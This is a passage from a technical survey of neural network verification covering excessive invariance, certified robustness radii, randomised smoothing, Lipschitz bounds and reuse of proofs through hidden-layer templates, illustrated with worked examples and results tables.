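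These experiments compare outputs, and a difference in outputs doesn't show how far apart the activations were. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) use a first-order Taylor expansion to estimate how much the log-probability of the next token changes between two prompts. The estimate is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the prompts' internal vectors, so it can be large when the vectors are far apart or the gradient is steep. They report that prompts with the same meaning disperse inside the model, which makes the upper bound on the change too high to guarantee similar outputs. A high upper bound doesn't prove that the outputs differ, but theirs correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. They also find that the template around a question usually affects the output scores more than the question does, so two phrasings of one question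 may be further apart than two questions in the same template.

### Different inputs with the same activation

The small example network shows how excessive invariance arises. The inputs (0.35, 0.65) and (0, 1) both add up to 1 and both leave the second hidden neuron off, so they have the same activation, (1.0, 0), and the later layers treat them identically. The template verified for the original input (0.6, 0.4) contains this activation, which proves that the network assigns (0, 1) to class A. If people would assign (0, 1) to class B, the network's answer is wrong even though the proof is valid.

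Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues produced the same effect in a full-sized image classifier (*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2018). They trained an invertible network, one whose exact input can be calculated from the final layer's output. Its ImageNet error rate was 29.5 per cent, close to the 28.7 per cent of the standard network VGG19. The final layer had as many numbers as the input, but the classifier used only 1,000 of them, one score for each class. The researchers combined the 1,000 scores from one image with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. A search produced nearly the same result with ResNet-152, which is not invertible.

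Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to identify the class in the training data, but not for using the rest of the evidence, even if a person would rely on it. In their invertible network, different images can have the same scores but must have different activations at every earlier layer. A template at an earlier layer could therefore contain one image's activations and exclude the other's.

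In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this problem layer by layer. In research on perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot distinguish, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same colour. A model metamer is an input whose activation at some layer matches that of a natural image or sound. The researchers made each one by adjusting random noise until its activation matched. They kept it only if the match was much closer than for random pairs of training examples and the network assigned both inputs to the same class.

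People then sorted the images into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers tested ten vision networks, with just over 20 participants in each of two experiments. People could recognise many metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell with depth, nearly to chance at the last layers. The networks classified the same metamers as accurately as the natural images. The pattern was the same for two speech networks, with listeners identifying one of 793 words. People could also hardly recognise late-layer metamers from networks trained without class labels.

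Most late-layer metamers resemble noise, so a car's camera is unlikely to record one by chance. The altered images from Sabour and colleagues are more troubling because they look like ordinary photographs. In one example, an altered photograph of a car has almost the same activation as a photograph of a dog. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same image can be evidence of excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance, depending on the reference image. In this example, the network is too sensitive if the altered image is compared with the original car photograph, and too invariant if it is compared with the dog photograph.

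### A constant label can be the wrong label

A robustness certificate guarantees that the network gives every input in a region the same label, but that label is correct throughout the region only if people would also give it to every input there. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, which they define as inputs within distance ε of an original input that the network assigns to the same class as the original but people assign to a different one.

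For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the allowed distance. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit. At ε = 0.4 in the ℓ∞ norm, 37 per cent of the automatic alterations and 88 per cent of the manual ones succeeded.

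Tramèr and colleagues then ran a classifier whose certified accuracy on the MNIST test set was at least 87 per cent at the same radius. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original digit's label 96 per cent of the time but matched the human labels only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the human labels 12 per cent of the time. The certificates were mathematically correct, but changes of up to 0.4 per pixel can turn one digit into another.

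This is less of a problem at smaller radii. At ε = 0.3, the automatic alterations succeeded on 21 per cent of the images, and many MNIST experiments use a radius of only 0.1. Unlike a small ball, however, a template at a hidden layer does not limit how much an image can change. In the example network, (0, 1) differs from the original input by 0.6 in each coordinate, six times the certified radius, yet its activation is still inside the template. Transferring results through activations can therefore bring the problem back even when the certified radius is small.

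The template does not make the certificate any less sound, since verifying (0, 1) from scratch would also show that the network assigns it to A. But when the network classified x correctly and the activation of a new input x′ lies in the template for x, the answer for x′ is correct only if people also give x and x′ the same label. A calculation with the network's own activations cannot establish this, because a metamer passes such a test as easily as a second photograph of the same object.

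There is also no easy way to define a distance that avoids the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify every input correctly by choosing the nearest of a set of labelled examples, one per class.

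Comparing two inputs with a second network would expose some false matches but might miss others. Feather and colleagues found that when people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not classify them correctly either, which suggests that much of the invariance is specific to one network. Sabour and colleagues tested their altered images on other networks, which misclassified 54 per cent of them on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

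### What robust training changes

Adversarial training and certified training both aim to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Adversarial training searches for small changes that cause errors and trains the network to give the altered images their original labels. Certified training uses bounds, such as those from interval propagation. Most studies of how such training affects activations have used adversarial training.

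Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, searched for changes to a source image that would match its last hidden activations to those of an unrelated target image. They tested standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. In the standard network, very small changes to the source could bring the activations close together. In the adversarially trained network, the activations stayed far apart until the search was allowed changes much larger than those used in training. With no limit on the changes, the search produced images that resembled the target, even when the target's class was not in the training data.

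This suggests that robust training can reduce both failures at the last hidden layer, making the activations of similar images harder to separate and images with similar activations look more alike. The evidence is limited because a failed search does not prove that no counterexample exists, and Engstrom and colleagues show the resemblance mainly with example images.

Feather and colleagues tested the second effect with human participants. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in every vision network they tried, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Even with adversarial training, people could not fully recognise the metamers from late layers. Across 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant).

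Robust training can make a network's labels less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on altered digits that people had assigned to a new class. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched the new human labels 33 per cent of the time, while those of a network adversarially trained for that radius never did. The match rate fell as the training radius grew. The training objective favours a single label for the whole ball around an image. If people label one image in that ball 3 and another 5, a network that gives both the same label must be wrong about at least one. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

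The two sets of results are compatible. Engstrom and colleagues studied activations at the last hidden layer, while Tramèr and colleagues studied the class assigned to inputs within a fixed distance of the original. A robust network can produce clearly different activations for a 3 and for a copy altered to look like a 5, yet still classify both as 3. If the template for that class contains both activations, it certifies both answers.

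The mismatch between robustness and human labels also appears in larger image classifiers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two classes, giving ten judgements per image. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, while the four classifiers tested predicted it only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time.

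The average agreement with participants across the four classifiers had to be about 50 per cent, because whenever two classifiers choose opposite answers, a person agrees with exactly one of them. However, none of the four did much better than the others. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the images, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Reznik and colleagues selected these images to cause disagreement, so the figures don't describe ordinary photographs, but they do show that even leading robust classifiers can give a clear image a label that most people would reject.

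### Worst cases and typical cases

Most of the image experiments above searched for changes that cause failures, and random changes have very different effects. Szegedy and colleagues tested both kinds of change on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 made the network misclassify every image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, so testing with noise alone would not have revealed any failures.

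A certificate covers every point in its region, so it must hold even in the worst case. If 10,000 randomly perturbed copies of an image all pass, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. But the region could still contain an adversarial example, and an attacker would not search for it at random.

Typical behaviour is enough to decide which earlier proof to try first, since a wrong guess only wastes time. It is also enough to estimate how often new inputs from the same source will have the verified property, provided nobody has chosen them to cause errors. Typical behaviour is a weaker guide for language models, because ordinary paraphrases can change the answer.

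## How close is close enough

A verification result for one input transfers to another when the distance between the inputs, or between their activations, is smaller than a proven limit. That limit can be the radius of an existing certificate or can be derived from a bound on how fast the network's scores change. Without such a limit, closeness doesn't guarantee that the result transfers, because two inputs can look alike and still have distant activations.

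### A smaller ball inside a certified one

Suppose a verifier has certified that the network gives the same class to every point within distance r of x. A second input x′ lies at distance d from x, measured in the same norm, and d is less than r. Then x′ automatically has a certificate of radius r − d. The proof is the triangle inequality. If a point z is within r − d of x′, then

‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ (r − d) + d = r,

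so z lies in the original ball and has the same class as x.

In the small example network, the verifier certified an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around x = (0.6, 0.4). The input x′ = (0.65, 0.42) is 0.05 away, so it has a certificate of radius 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. The true radius at both inputs is about 0.2. Much of the shortfall arises because the original certificate stopped at 0.1. If the verifier had certified the full 0.2 around x, the certificate around x′ would have radius 0.15.

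The largest radius that the original certificate alone guarantees around x′ is r − d. Any larger ball around x′ extends outside the original ball on the side away from x, where the certificate does not apply.

To give x′ a certificate of some required radius ε, the original radius r must be at least d + ε, where d is the distance between x and x′. Verification runs often test only a single radius. If the application requires ε = 4/255 and the verifier certified exactly 4/255 around x, the transferred radius is too small for every neighbour, however close it is. A certificate of 8/255 would be enough for all neighbours up to 4/255 away, but larger balls are harder to verify. When several verified inputs are available, the best one to transfer from has the largest r − d, and it may not be the nearest.

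The requirement to use the same norm matters in high dimensions. The ℓ∞ distance between two images never exceeds their ℓ2 distance, so an ℓ2 distance can safely be used as d when the certificate is in ℓ∞. The reverse is unsafe because the ℓ2 distance can be as much as √n times the ℓ∞ distance for an image with n pixel values, a factor of 28 for MNIST.

### Randomised smoothing

The r − d rule also works for certificates based on sampling. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) take a base classifier f, which can be any network, and certify a smoothed classifier g built from it instead of f itself. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to output when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel of x.

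If f outputs the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g returns the top class everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An input x′ at an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 therefore has a certificate of radius 0.64 − 0.2 = 0.44.

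Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) give a different proof of the same formula in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and it also bounds the class probability at x′. They prove that Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit the input moves. In the example, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 at x, so at x′ it is at least 1.28 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.88, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.81. Multiplying 0.88 by σ gives the same radius as before, 0.44. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a base classifier with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the move from x to x′. For other base classifiers, fresh sampling at x′ may give a larger radius.

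Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each input. They allow a 0.1 per cent chance that the resulting certificate is false. The same confidence level applies at x′, because if the lower bound on p_A is correct, the whole ball is valid and so is every certificate transferred from it. This holds even for a thousand neighbours chosen after seeing the result. A thousand separate certifications would each carry a 0.1 per cent risk. If the errors were independent and as frequent as allowed, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 63 per cent.

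The risk adds up when a user certifies many inputs and then picks the one most favourable for x′. With 50 candidates, the upper bound on the failure probability rises to 5 per cent.

Transfer can save a lot of time. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, whereas the r − d rule requires computing only a distance. But the guarantee applies to the ideal classifier g, not to f or to any sampled approximation of g. A system that classifies x′ by sampling may abstain because no class leads by a large enough margin. With σ = 0.25, the system abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet images with 100 samples and on 1 per cent with 10,000. Near the edge of the certified ball, where the top class may have barely more than half of the probability, an attacker can make the system abstain much more often.

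### Margins and Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant can provide a certificate for every input without first verifying a ball around any of them. A network has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its vector of scores by more than Ld. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that such a network keeps its class for every change to x smaller than

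r = m / (√2 × L),

where m is the margin at x.

The √2 appears because two scores can move at once. If the input moves by d, the score vector moves by at most Ld. The gap between the top class and its rival closes fastest when the top score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount. Each then moves by at most Ld/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most 2 × Ld/√2 = √2 × Ld. As long as this is less than m, the top class stays ahead. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, states the certificate for general norms. In the ℓ∞ norm, the √2 becomes 2 because each score can move by the full Ld.

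Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version, which treats the final layer separately. For each rival class, it multiplies the constant of the earlier layers by the length of the difference between the two classes' final weight vectors. In the small network, the margin at x = (0.6, 0.4) is 0.8 and the first layer has a constant of √2. The final layer computes A − B as a₁ − 2a₂, so the difference between the weight vectors is (1, −2), which has length √5. The certified radius is therefore 0.8/(√2 × √5) ≈ 0.25, which happens to be exact, while the simpler formula gives 0.17.

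The constant L depends only on the network, so Tsuzuku and colleagues calculate it once after training. Each new input then needs only its own margin. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks designed around such constants, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) accordingly state that a certificate takes one forward pass, meaning one ordinary run of the network.

Here it makes sense to reuse the constant L, which took the most work to compute and applies to every input. The r − d rule still holds but is unnecessary for x′. The margin at x′ is at least m − √2 × Ld, so the radius calculated from that margin is at least r − d and usually larger.

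### The same bound at a hidden layer

The same argument works from an intermediate layer. Let F be the first k layers of the network, R the remaining layers, and K the Lipschitz constant of R. Every activation within m/(√2 × K) of F(x) leads to the same class as x, whatever input produced it. If the margin m is 2 and K is 10, this distance is 2/(√2 × 10), or about 0.14.

For a single new input, this is hardly worth knowing, because running the remaining layers would reveal its class anyway. The bound is more useful for certifying a ball around x′. Let J be the Lipschitz constant of F, and let δ be the distance between the activations F(x) and F(x′). A ball of radius ρ around x′ produces activations within Jρ of F(x′), and hence within δ + Jρ of F(x). All of them lead to the same class if

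ρ < (m/(√2 × K) − δ) / J.

Suppose J is 5 and the two activations are 0.04 apart. Then x′ has a certificate of radius (0.14 − 0.04)/5 = 0.02. The formula does not use the pixel distance between x and x′, so the radius would still be 0.02 if x′ were a full unit away and the activations were still 0.04 apart. At the input, the combined constant is at most 5 × 10 = 50, which gives a ball of radius 0.028 around x, so the r − d rule would certify nothing for x′ at that distance.

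The r − d rule is the worst case of the rule that uses δ. If all we know about the activations is that F stretched the distance between the inputs by a factor of at most J, δ could be as large as Jd. Substituting Jd for δ in the formula gives m/(√2 × JK) − d, which is r − d. Measuring δ directly replaces the worst possible stretching with the stretching that actually occurred. The transfer argument uses its second premise here, that similar inputs have nearby activations.

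In the small network, the sharper version gives a hidden-layer radius of 0.8/√5, about 0.36, around x's activation. The activation of (0.35, 0.65) is only 0.1 away, so its class is guaranteed. The activation of (0.85, 0.15), which leads to class B, is 0.5 away and so outside the radius. The activation (1.0, 0.4), which leads to A but was outside the box template, is 0.3 away, so its class is now guaranteed too. The input (0.35, 0.65) also gets a certified ball, whose size depends on the method.

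| Method | Certified ℓ2 radius around (0.35, 0.65) |
|---|---|
| r − d rule at the input | None, because d = 0.35 is more than r = 0.25 |
| Transfer at the hidden layer | 0.18 |
| The new input's own margin | 0.32 |
| Exact calculation | 0.57 |

With the same constants, a certificate computed from the new input's own margin is always at least as strong as one obtained by hidden-layer transfer. The transfer formula uses m − √2 × Kδ as the margin at x′, and the actual margin can't be lower than that. Transferring a pure Lipschitz certificate therefore saves only a run through the last few layers.

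Hidden-layer transfer is more useful when a slower, more exact verifier has already proved that a larger region around F(x) is safe. Suppose the verifier proved a radius of 0.5 in the example, instead of the 0.14 that follows from the margin. The ball around x′ would then have a radius of (0.5 − 0.04)/5 = 0.092, more than four times the radius obtained from the margin, without running the slow verifier again. Proof sharing uses this idea with abstract states instead of balls.

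Two activations are close enough to guarantee the same class if the ratio √2 × Kδ/m is below 1. In the example with a margin of 2, it is 0.28. The ratio does not depend on the arbitrary units of activation distance, because rescaling one layer and compensating in the next changes δ and K by opposite factors.

### Why calculated constants are too large

These guarantees are only as tight as the Lipschitz constants they use. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) summarises the usual calculation for fully connected and convolutional networks. The norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so the product of all the layers' norms is a valid constant for the network. This product can be far larger than the smallest valid constant, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard.

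The product of the layers' norms overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a norm of 10, so the product is 100. But together they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. ReLUs add to the error because a neuron that is off passes on no change, while the product is calculated as if every neuron were on.

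The layer bounds that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet multiply to nearly 800,000. With a margin of 2, the certified radius would be less than two millionths. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one value by a single brightness step moves the image by 0.004, about 2,000 times the certified radius.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where precision is lost in a small convolutional network for 28 × 28 images. They compared the product bound with estimates of the network's true Lipschitz constant, both over all inputs (global) and near each input (local). They then compared the radius implied by the local constant with the size of the smallest adversarial change an attack could find. The table gives the factor lost at each step, for ordinary training and for their own method, Lipschitz-margin training.

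| Step | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| From global constant to product of layer bounds | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| From local constant to global constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| From smallest adversarial change found to local constant | 1.82 | 1.15 |
| Median certified ℓ2 radius | 0.012 | 1.02 |

In the ordinary network, nearly all of the loss came from multiplying the layer bounds. The researchers estimated the true constants from the steepest slopes they could find. These estimates may be too low, which would make the factor of 39.9 somewhat too high. The overall gap doesn't depend on those estimates. The median adversarial change found was 0.97, about 80 times the median certified radius.

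Lipschitz-margin training adds √2 × cL to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius the designer wants and L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The network can then reduce its training error only by making the correct class win by a large enough margin for that constant. The method raised the median certified radius 85-fold, mostly by making the product bound nearly accurate.

The gains were smaller on a 16-layer network that reads house numbers. More than half of the test images had certified radii above 0.029, and accuracy fell from 98.3 per cent with standard training to 96.4 per cent. A modified version had a median certified radius above 0.08 but an accuracy of only 86 per cent.

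### Networks with a constant of 1

Designers can avoid most of the looseness by building every layer so that it never increases distances. A network made of such layers is called 1-Lipschitz. The product of its layers' constants is at most 1 at any depth, so the certified radius is m/√2, or about 1.4 for a margin of 2.

The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Because it stretches every direction equally, the direction that one layer stretches most cannot be misaligned with the next layer's. However, the network cannot produce large margins by scaling up its weights. Two images that are 0.5 apart can differ in margin by at most 0.7, even if one shows a cat and the other a dog.

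In 2019, Cohen and colleagues described certificates from global Lipschitz constants as very loose for expressive networks, and considered smoothing the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has overtaken that assessment by training 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. It keeps the weight matrices exactly orthogonal throughout training and moves information between image positions by shifting features rather than by convolution. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the networks' certified accuracy is up to 8 per cent higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks. Unlike smoothing, these certificates involve no sampling, so a transferred certificate carries no failure probability and the network never needs to abstain.

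### Self-attention has no global constant

Language models and many image models use self-attention, which replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. A softmax function turns the dot products between vectors into the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Kim and colleagues prove that this operation has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

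Kim and colleagues' argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. In an example with three tokens, the values are 0, t and −t, and the attention weights' one parameter is 1. The first token has a dot product of 0 with every token, so it averages all three equally and its output is 0. If its value rises slightly, its attention shifts towards t and away from −t. Their formula gives the rate at which the output changes as the variance of the three values plus 1/3, which is 2t²/3 + 1/3. The rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. It grows without limit as t increases, so no constant bounds it for all inputs.

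If the inputs are bounded, a Lipschitz constant exists, but it depends on the range of the inputs and can also depend on the length of the text. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) prove in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that for n tokens in a bounded region, the constant grows no faster than √n, up to a fixed factor. They find that this bound is tight for reasonable lengths, and that a different bound, which doesn't depend on n, applies to very long sequences. Making a text four times as long doubles the √n bound for each attention layer. If the bounds for 12 such layers are multiplied together, this alone makes the total 4,096 times as large.

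Kim and colleagues propose replacing dot-product attention with a form that bases its weights on the distances between vectors. With some further restrictions on the weights, this form has a Lipschitz constant even for unbounded inputs. The Euclidean bound on that constant still grows slightly faster than √n. A model has to use this form of attention from the start, so the replacement does not help certify existing models.

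Text poses a more basic problem, which a small Lipschitz constant would not solve. The r − d rule and the Lipschitz bounds need a distance between inputs, and the usual norms don't define one between a sentence and a paraphrase with a different number of tokens.

### Certified radii and the distances between real images

For images, researchers can compare the distances between inputs with certified radii. In their main MNIST experiments, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen verify balls with radii from 0.03 to 0.1, but even the closest test images are 0.33 apart, and most are much further from their nearest neighbour. The radius would have to be at least 0.165 for any two balls to touch, and at least 0.33 for one image's certificate to cover another image.

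The gap arises because a slight shift in an image can change some pixels completely. Suppose a digit contains a sharp-edged vertical stroke 20 pixels tall, and a second image shows the same digit with the stroke one pixel further to the right. A person might not notice the difference, but 20 pixels change from black to white and 20 from white to black. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, which is six times the median radius that Tsuzuku and colleagues certified with their special training.

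On CIFAR-10, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen use a radius of 0.001. Standard image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so two different images differ by at least 1/255, or 0.0039, in at least one value. A ball of radius 0.001 around a CIFAR-10 image therefore contains no other image that such a file can store. The certificate is still useful for comparing networks, but it can't be transferred to another such image.

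Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, compared all pairs of MNIST images with the same label. In every class, even the closest pair was much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius used in the 2021 verification competition. They report that certified balls around training images would cover none of the test images. They seem to have inferred this from the distances, rather than by trying to find the largest certifiable ball around every training image.

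An example from Geng and colleagues suggests that larger balls would not solve the problem. For a test image of the digit 1, they found the closest training image. The network misclassifies an altered image only 0.2 away from that training image, and the test image is much further away. No sound verifier could certify a ball around the training image large enough to reach the test image, because the ball would also contain the misclassified image. They therefore replace balls with conditions on which neurons are on or off, and one such condition covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1.

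A more robust network can have larger certificates. With certificates of radius 0.4, like those of the classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the r − d rule would leave a radius of 0.07 for the closest pair of MNIST images. But changes of up to 0.4 can turn one digit into another, so certificates large enough to reach from one real image to another are also large enough to include images that people would label differently.

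Distances between images of different classes also limit the radii. If the network assigns two images to different classes, their certified balls cannot overlap, so the two radii cannot add up to more than the distance between the images. Widely separated classes therefore leave room for large radii, but this alone doesn't make transfer possible, because images within each class may be just as far apart.

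ImageNet photographs have many more pixels, so small changes add up to larger ℓ2 distances. Making every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour photograph one brightness step lighter moves it by √150,528/255, or about 1.5. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of their ImageNet test images with the correct class, and Salman and colleagues raised this to 56 per cent. At a radius of 2, which would cover the lighter copy, they certified 19 and 28 per cent respectively. So for most photographs, these methods could not transfer a correct result even to a copy that looks the same as the original.

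Near-duplicates are the exception. If a fixed camera takes two pictures of a motionless scene, and sensor noise makes each pixel value differ by at most two brightness steps between them, the pictures are at most 2/255 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. A certificate of radius 8/255 for the first then gives the second a radius of at least 6/255. Copies of a file saved with very light compression may also be close enough. If the camera moves enough to shift edges by a pixel, the distance is usually far too large, and any transfer has to happen at a hidden layer.

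## Proof sharing: reusing an intermediate step of an earlier proof

Most pairs of similar images are too far apart in pixels for the r − d rule, but the sets of activations they produce may still overlap at a hidden layer. Proof sharing therefore stores a verified box of activations as a template. If all the activations from a later input's ε-ball fall inside the template, the full ε-ball is certified and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

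*Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (Sprecher, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, by the same five researchers, revised it a year later. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) use the term "proof transfer" differently in *Proof transfer for fast certification of multiple approximate neural networks*, where they transfer proofs from one network to compressed versions of it rather than from one input to another. Their tool, FANC, was up to 4.1 times as fast as running the zonotope-based verifier DeepZ from scratch on each version.

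### Building a template and matching it

The basic procedure builds a template from one image x at a chosen layer k.

1. A binary search looks for the largest ε at which the verifier can certify the ε-ball around x.
2. The verifier propagates this ball through the first k layers. The result is a zonotope that encloses every activation the ball can produce at layer k.
3. The program replaces the zonotope with its bounding box, the smallest box that contains it.
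4. A second binary search scales the box about its centre. It looks for the largest scaling factor at which the verifier can still prove that the remaining layers map the whole box to x's class. The scaled box becomes the template.

A factor above 1 enlarges the box, and a factor below 1 shrinks it. Shrinking is sometimes necessary because the bounding box has corners outside the zonotope, and the network may assign those corners to another class.

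For a later query, the verifier propagates the new region to layer k and checks whether its bounding box fits inside the template. If so, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier continues from layer k with the zonotope it has already computed. The verifier can also store templates at several layers and try the earliest first.

In the small example network, the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0.4) gave a hidden box with a₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 and a₂ between 0 and 0.3. Scaling this box about its centre, (1.0, 0.15), by a factor β makes the lowest possible margin of class A over class B 0.7 − 0.5β, which is positive as long as β is below 1.4. With β = 1.3, the template allows a₁ between 0.74 and 1.26 and a₂ up to 0.345, and the lowest margin is 0.05. The table shows the results for four new balls, all of radius 0.1.

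| Centre of new ball | Range of a₁ | Range of a₂ | Fits the original box | Fits the enlarged template | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.65) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Class A, proved at the hidden layer |
| (0.62, 0.41) | 0.83 to 1.23 | 0 to 0.31 | No | Yes | Class A, proved at the hidden layer |
| (0.70, 0.40) | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.4 | No | No | Class A, proved at the last layer |
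| (0.85, 0.15) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | No | No | No proof, because the centre is in class B |

The second ball matches only because of the enlargement. The third doesn't match, although the network assigns all of it to class A. The verifier therefore analyses the last layer as usual and finds a margin of at least 0.1.

### Why a match is a proof

Because the verifier is sound, the new region's abstract state S encloses every activation that the region can produce at layer k. The containment check shows that the template T encloses S. The verifier has already proved that the remaining layers map every point of T to the stated class, so the network assigns every input in the new region to that class.

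This argument doesn't depend on similarity or on how the program found the template, so the search for good templates can use heuristics. Binary search, for example, assumes that if a ball verifies, every smaller ball around the same point does too. DeepZ does not always behave this way, so the search may miss the largest ball, but any template it returns has still passed verification.

Sprecher and colleagues also prove that sharing loses no certificates. A query that matches no template gets the same analysis as it would without sharing, as long as the verifier's result at each layer depends only on its results at earlier layers, as it does for DeepZ. Sharing could gain certificates if a more exact verifier checked the templates, because a template might then cover queries that DeepZ alone could not prove. The researchers saw no such gain in one set of experiments that used an exact solver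 for this check.

### Why the templates are boxes

A match saves time only if the check takes less time than the layers it replaces. With a box as the template, the check compares one lower and one upper bound for each neuron, so a layer of 200 neurons needs 400 comparisons. Passing a single vector through the next layer of the same size takes 40,000 multiplications, and a zonotope consists of many vectors.

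The query can still be a zonotope. If A[i, j] is the coefficient of shared term j in neuron i's value, the bounding box extends from the centre in neuron i's direction by

wᵢ = |A[i, 1]| + |A[i, 2]| + … + |A[i, q]|,

where q is the number of shared terms. The program calculates these widths and then compares two boxes.

Other template shapes would fit the verified set more closely but make the check too slow. Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another generally requires enumerating corners or faces, whose number grows exponentially. For templates bounded by general linear constraints, each check requires solving a linear program, which Sprecher and colleagues consider too slow in practice.

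### Many queries about one image

The method's main use is to speed up large families of queries about a single image. Sprecher and colleagues build the templates for each image during its verification, which they call the online setting, so the time to build them counts towards the total.

In the first family, an attacker may change any 2 × 2 square of pixels. Checking every position takes 729 queries for an MNIST image and 961 for a CIFAR-10 image. The experiments used 100 images from each dataset and fully connected networks with either seven layers of 200 neurons or nine layers of 500. There was one template at each of layers 2 and 3.

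| Dataset and network | Queries verified | Queries matched to a template |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 × 200 | 97.0% | 94.1% |
| MNIST, 9 × 500 | 95.3% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 200 | 42.2% | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 × 500 | 46.2% | 34.2% |

Sharing made verification between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. On the smaller MNIST network, the time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Match rates on CIFAR-10 were low mainly because they include queries that DeepZ could not prove with or without templates. Both CIFAR-10 networks classify fewer than half of the images correctly, and a template cannot match a query whose property is false. Of the queries that DeepZ could prove, templates matched about 80 per cent on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and 74 per cent on the larger one.

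Adding more templates, by splitting the MNIST image into quarters and building one for each, raised the match rate only from 94.1 to 95.0 per cent. It also increased the time to 3.49 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds without any templates.

Choosing a layer involves a similar trade-off, because matching at an earlier layer saves more work but happens less often. On the smaller MNIST network, Sprecher and colleagues compared their speed-up with the maximum possible if every query had matched.

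| Layer of the template | Speed-up achieved | Upper limit with every query matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 4.02 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 2.01 |
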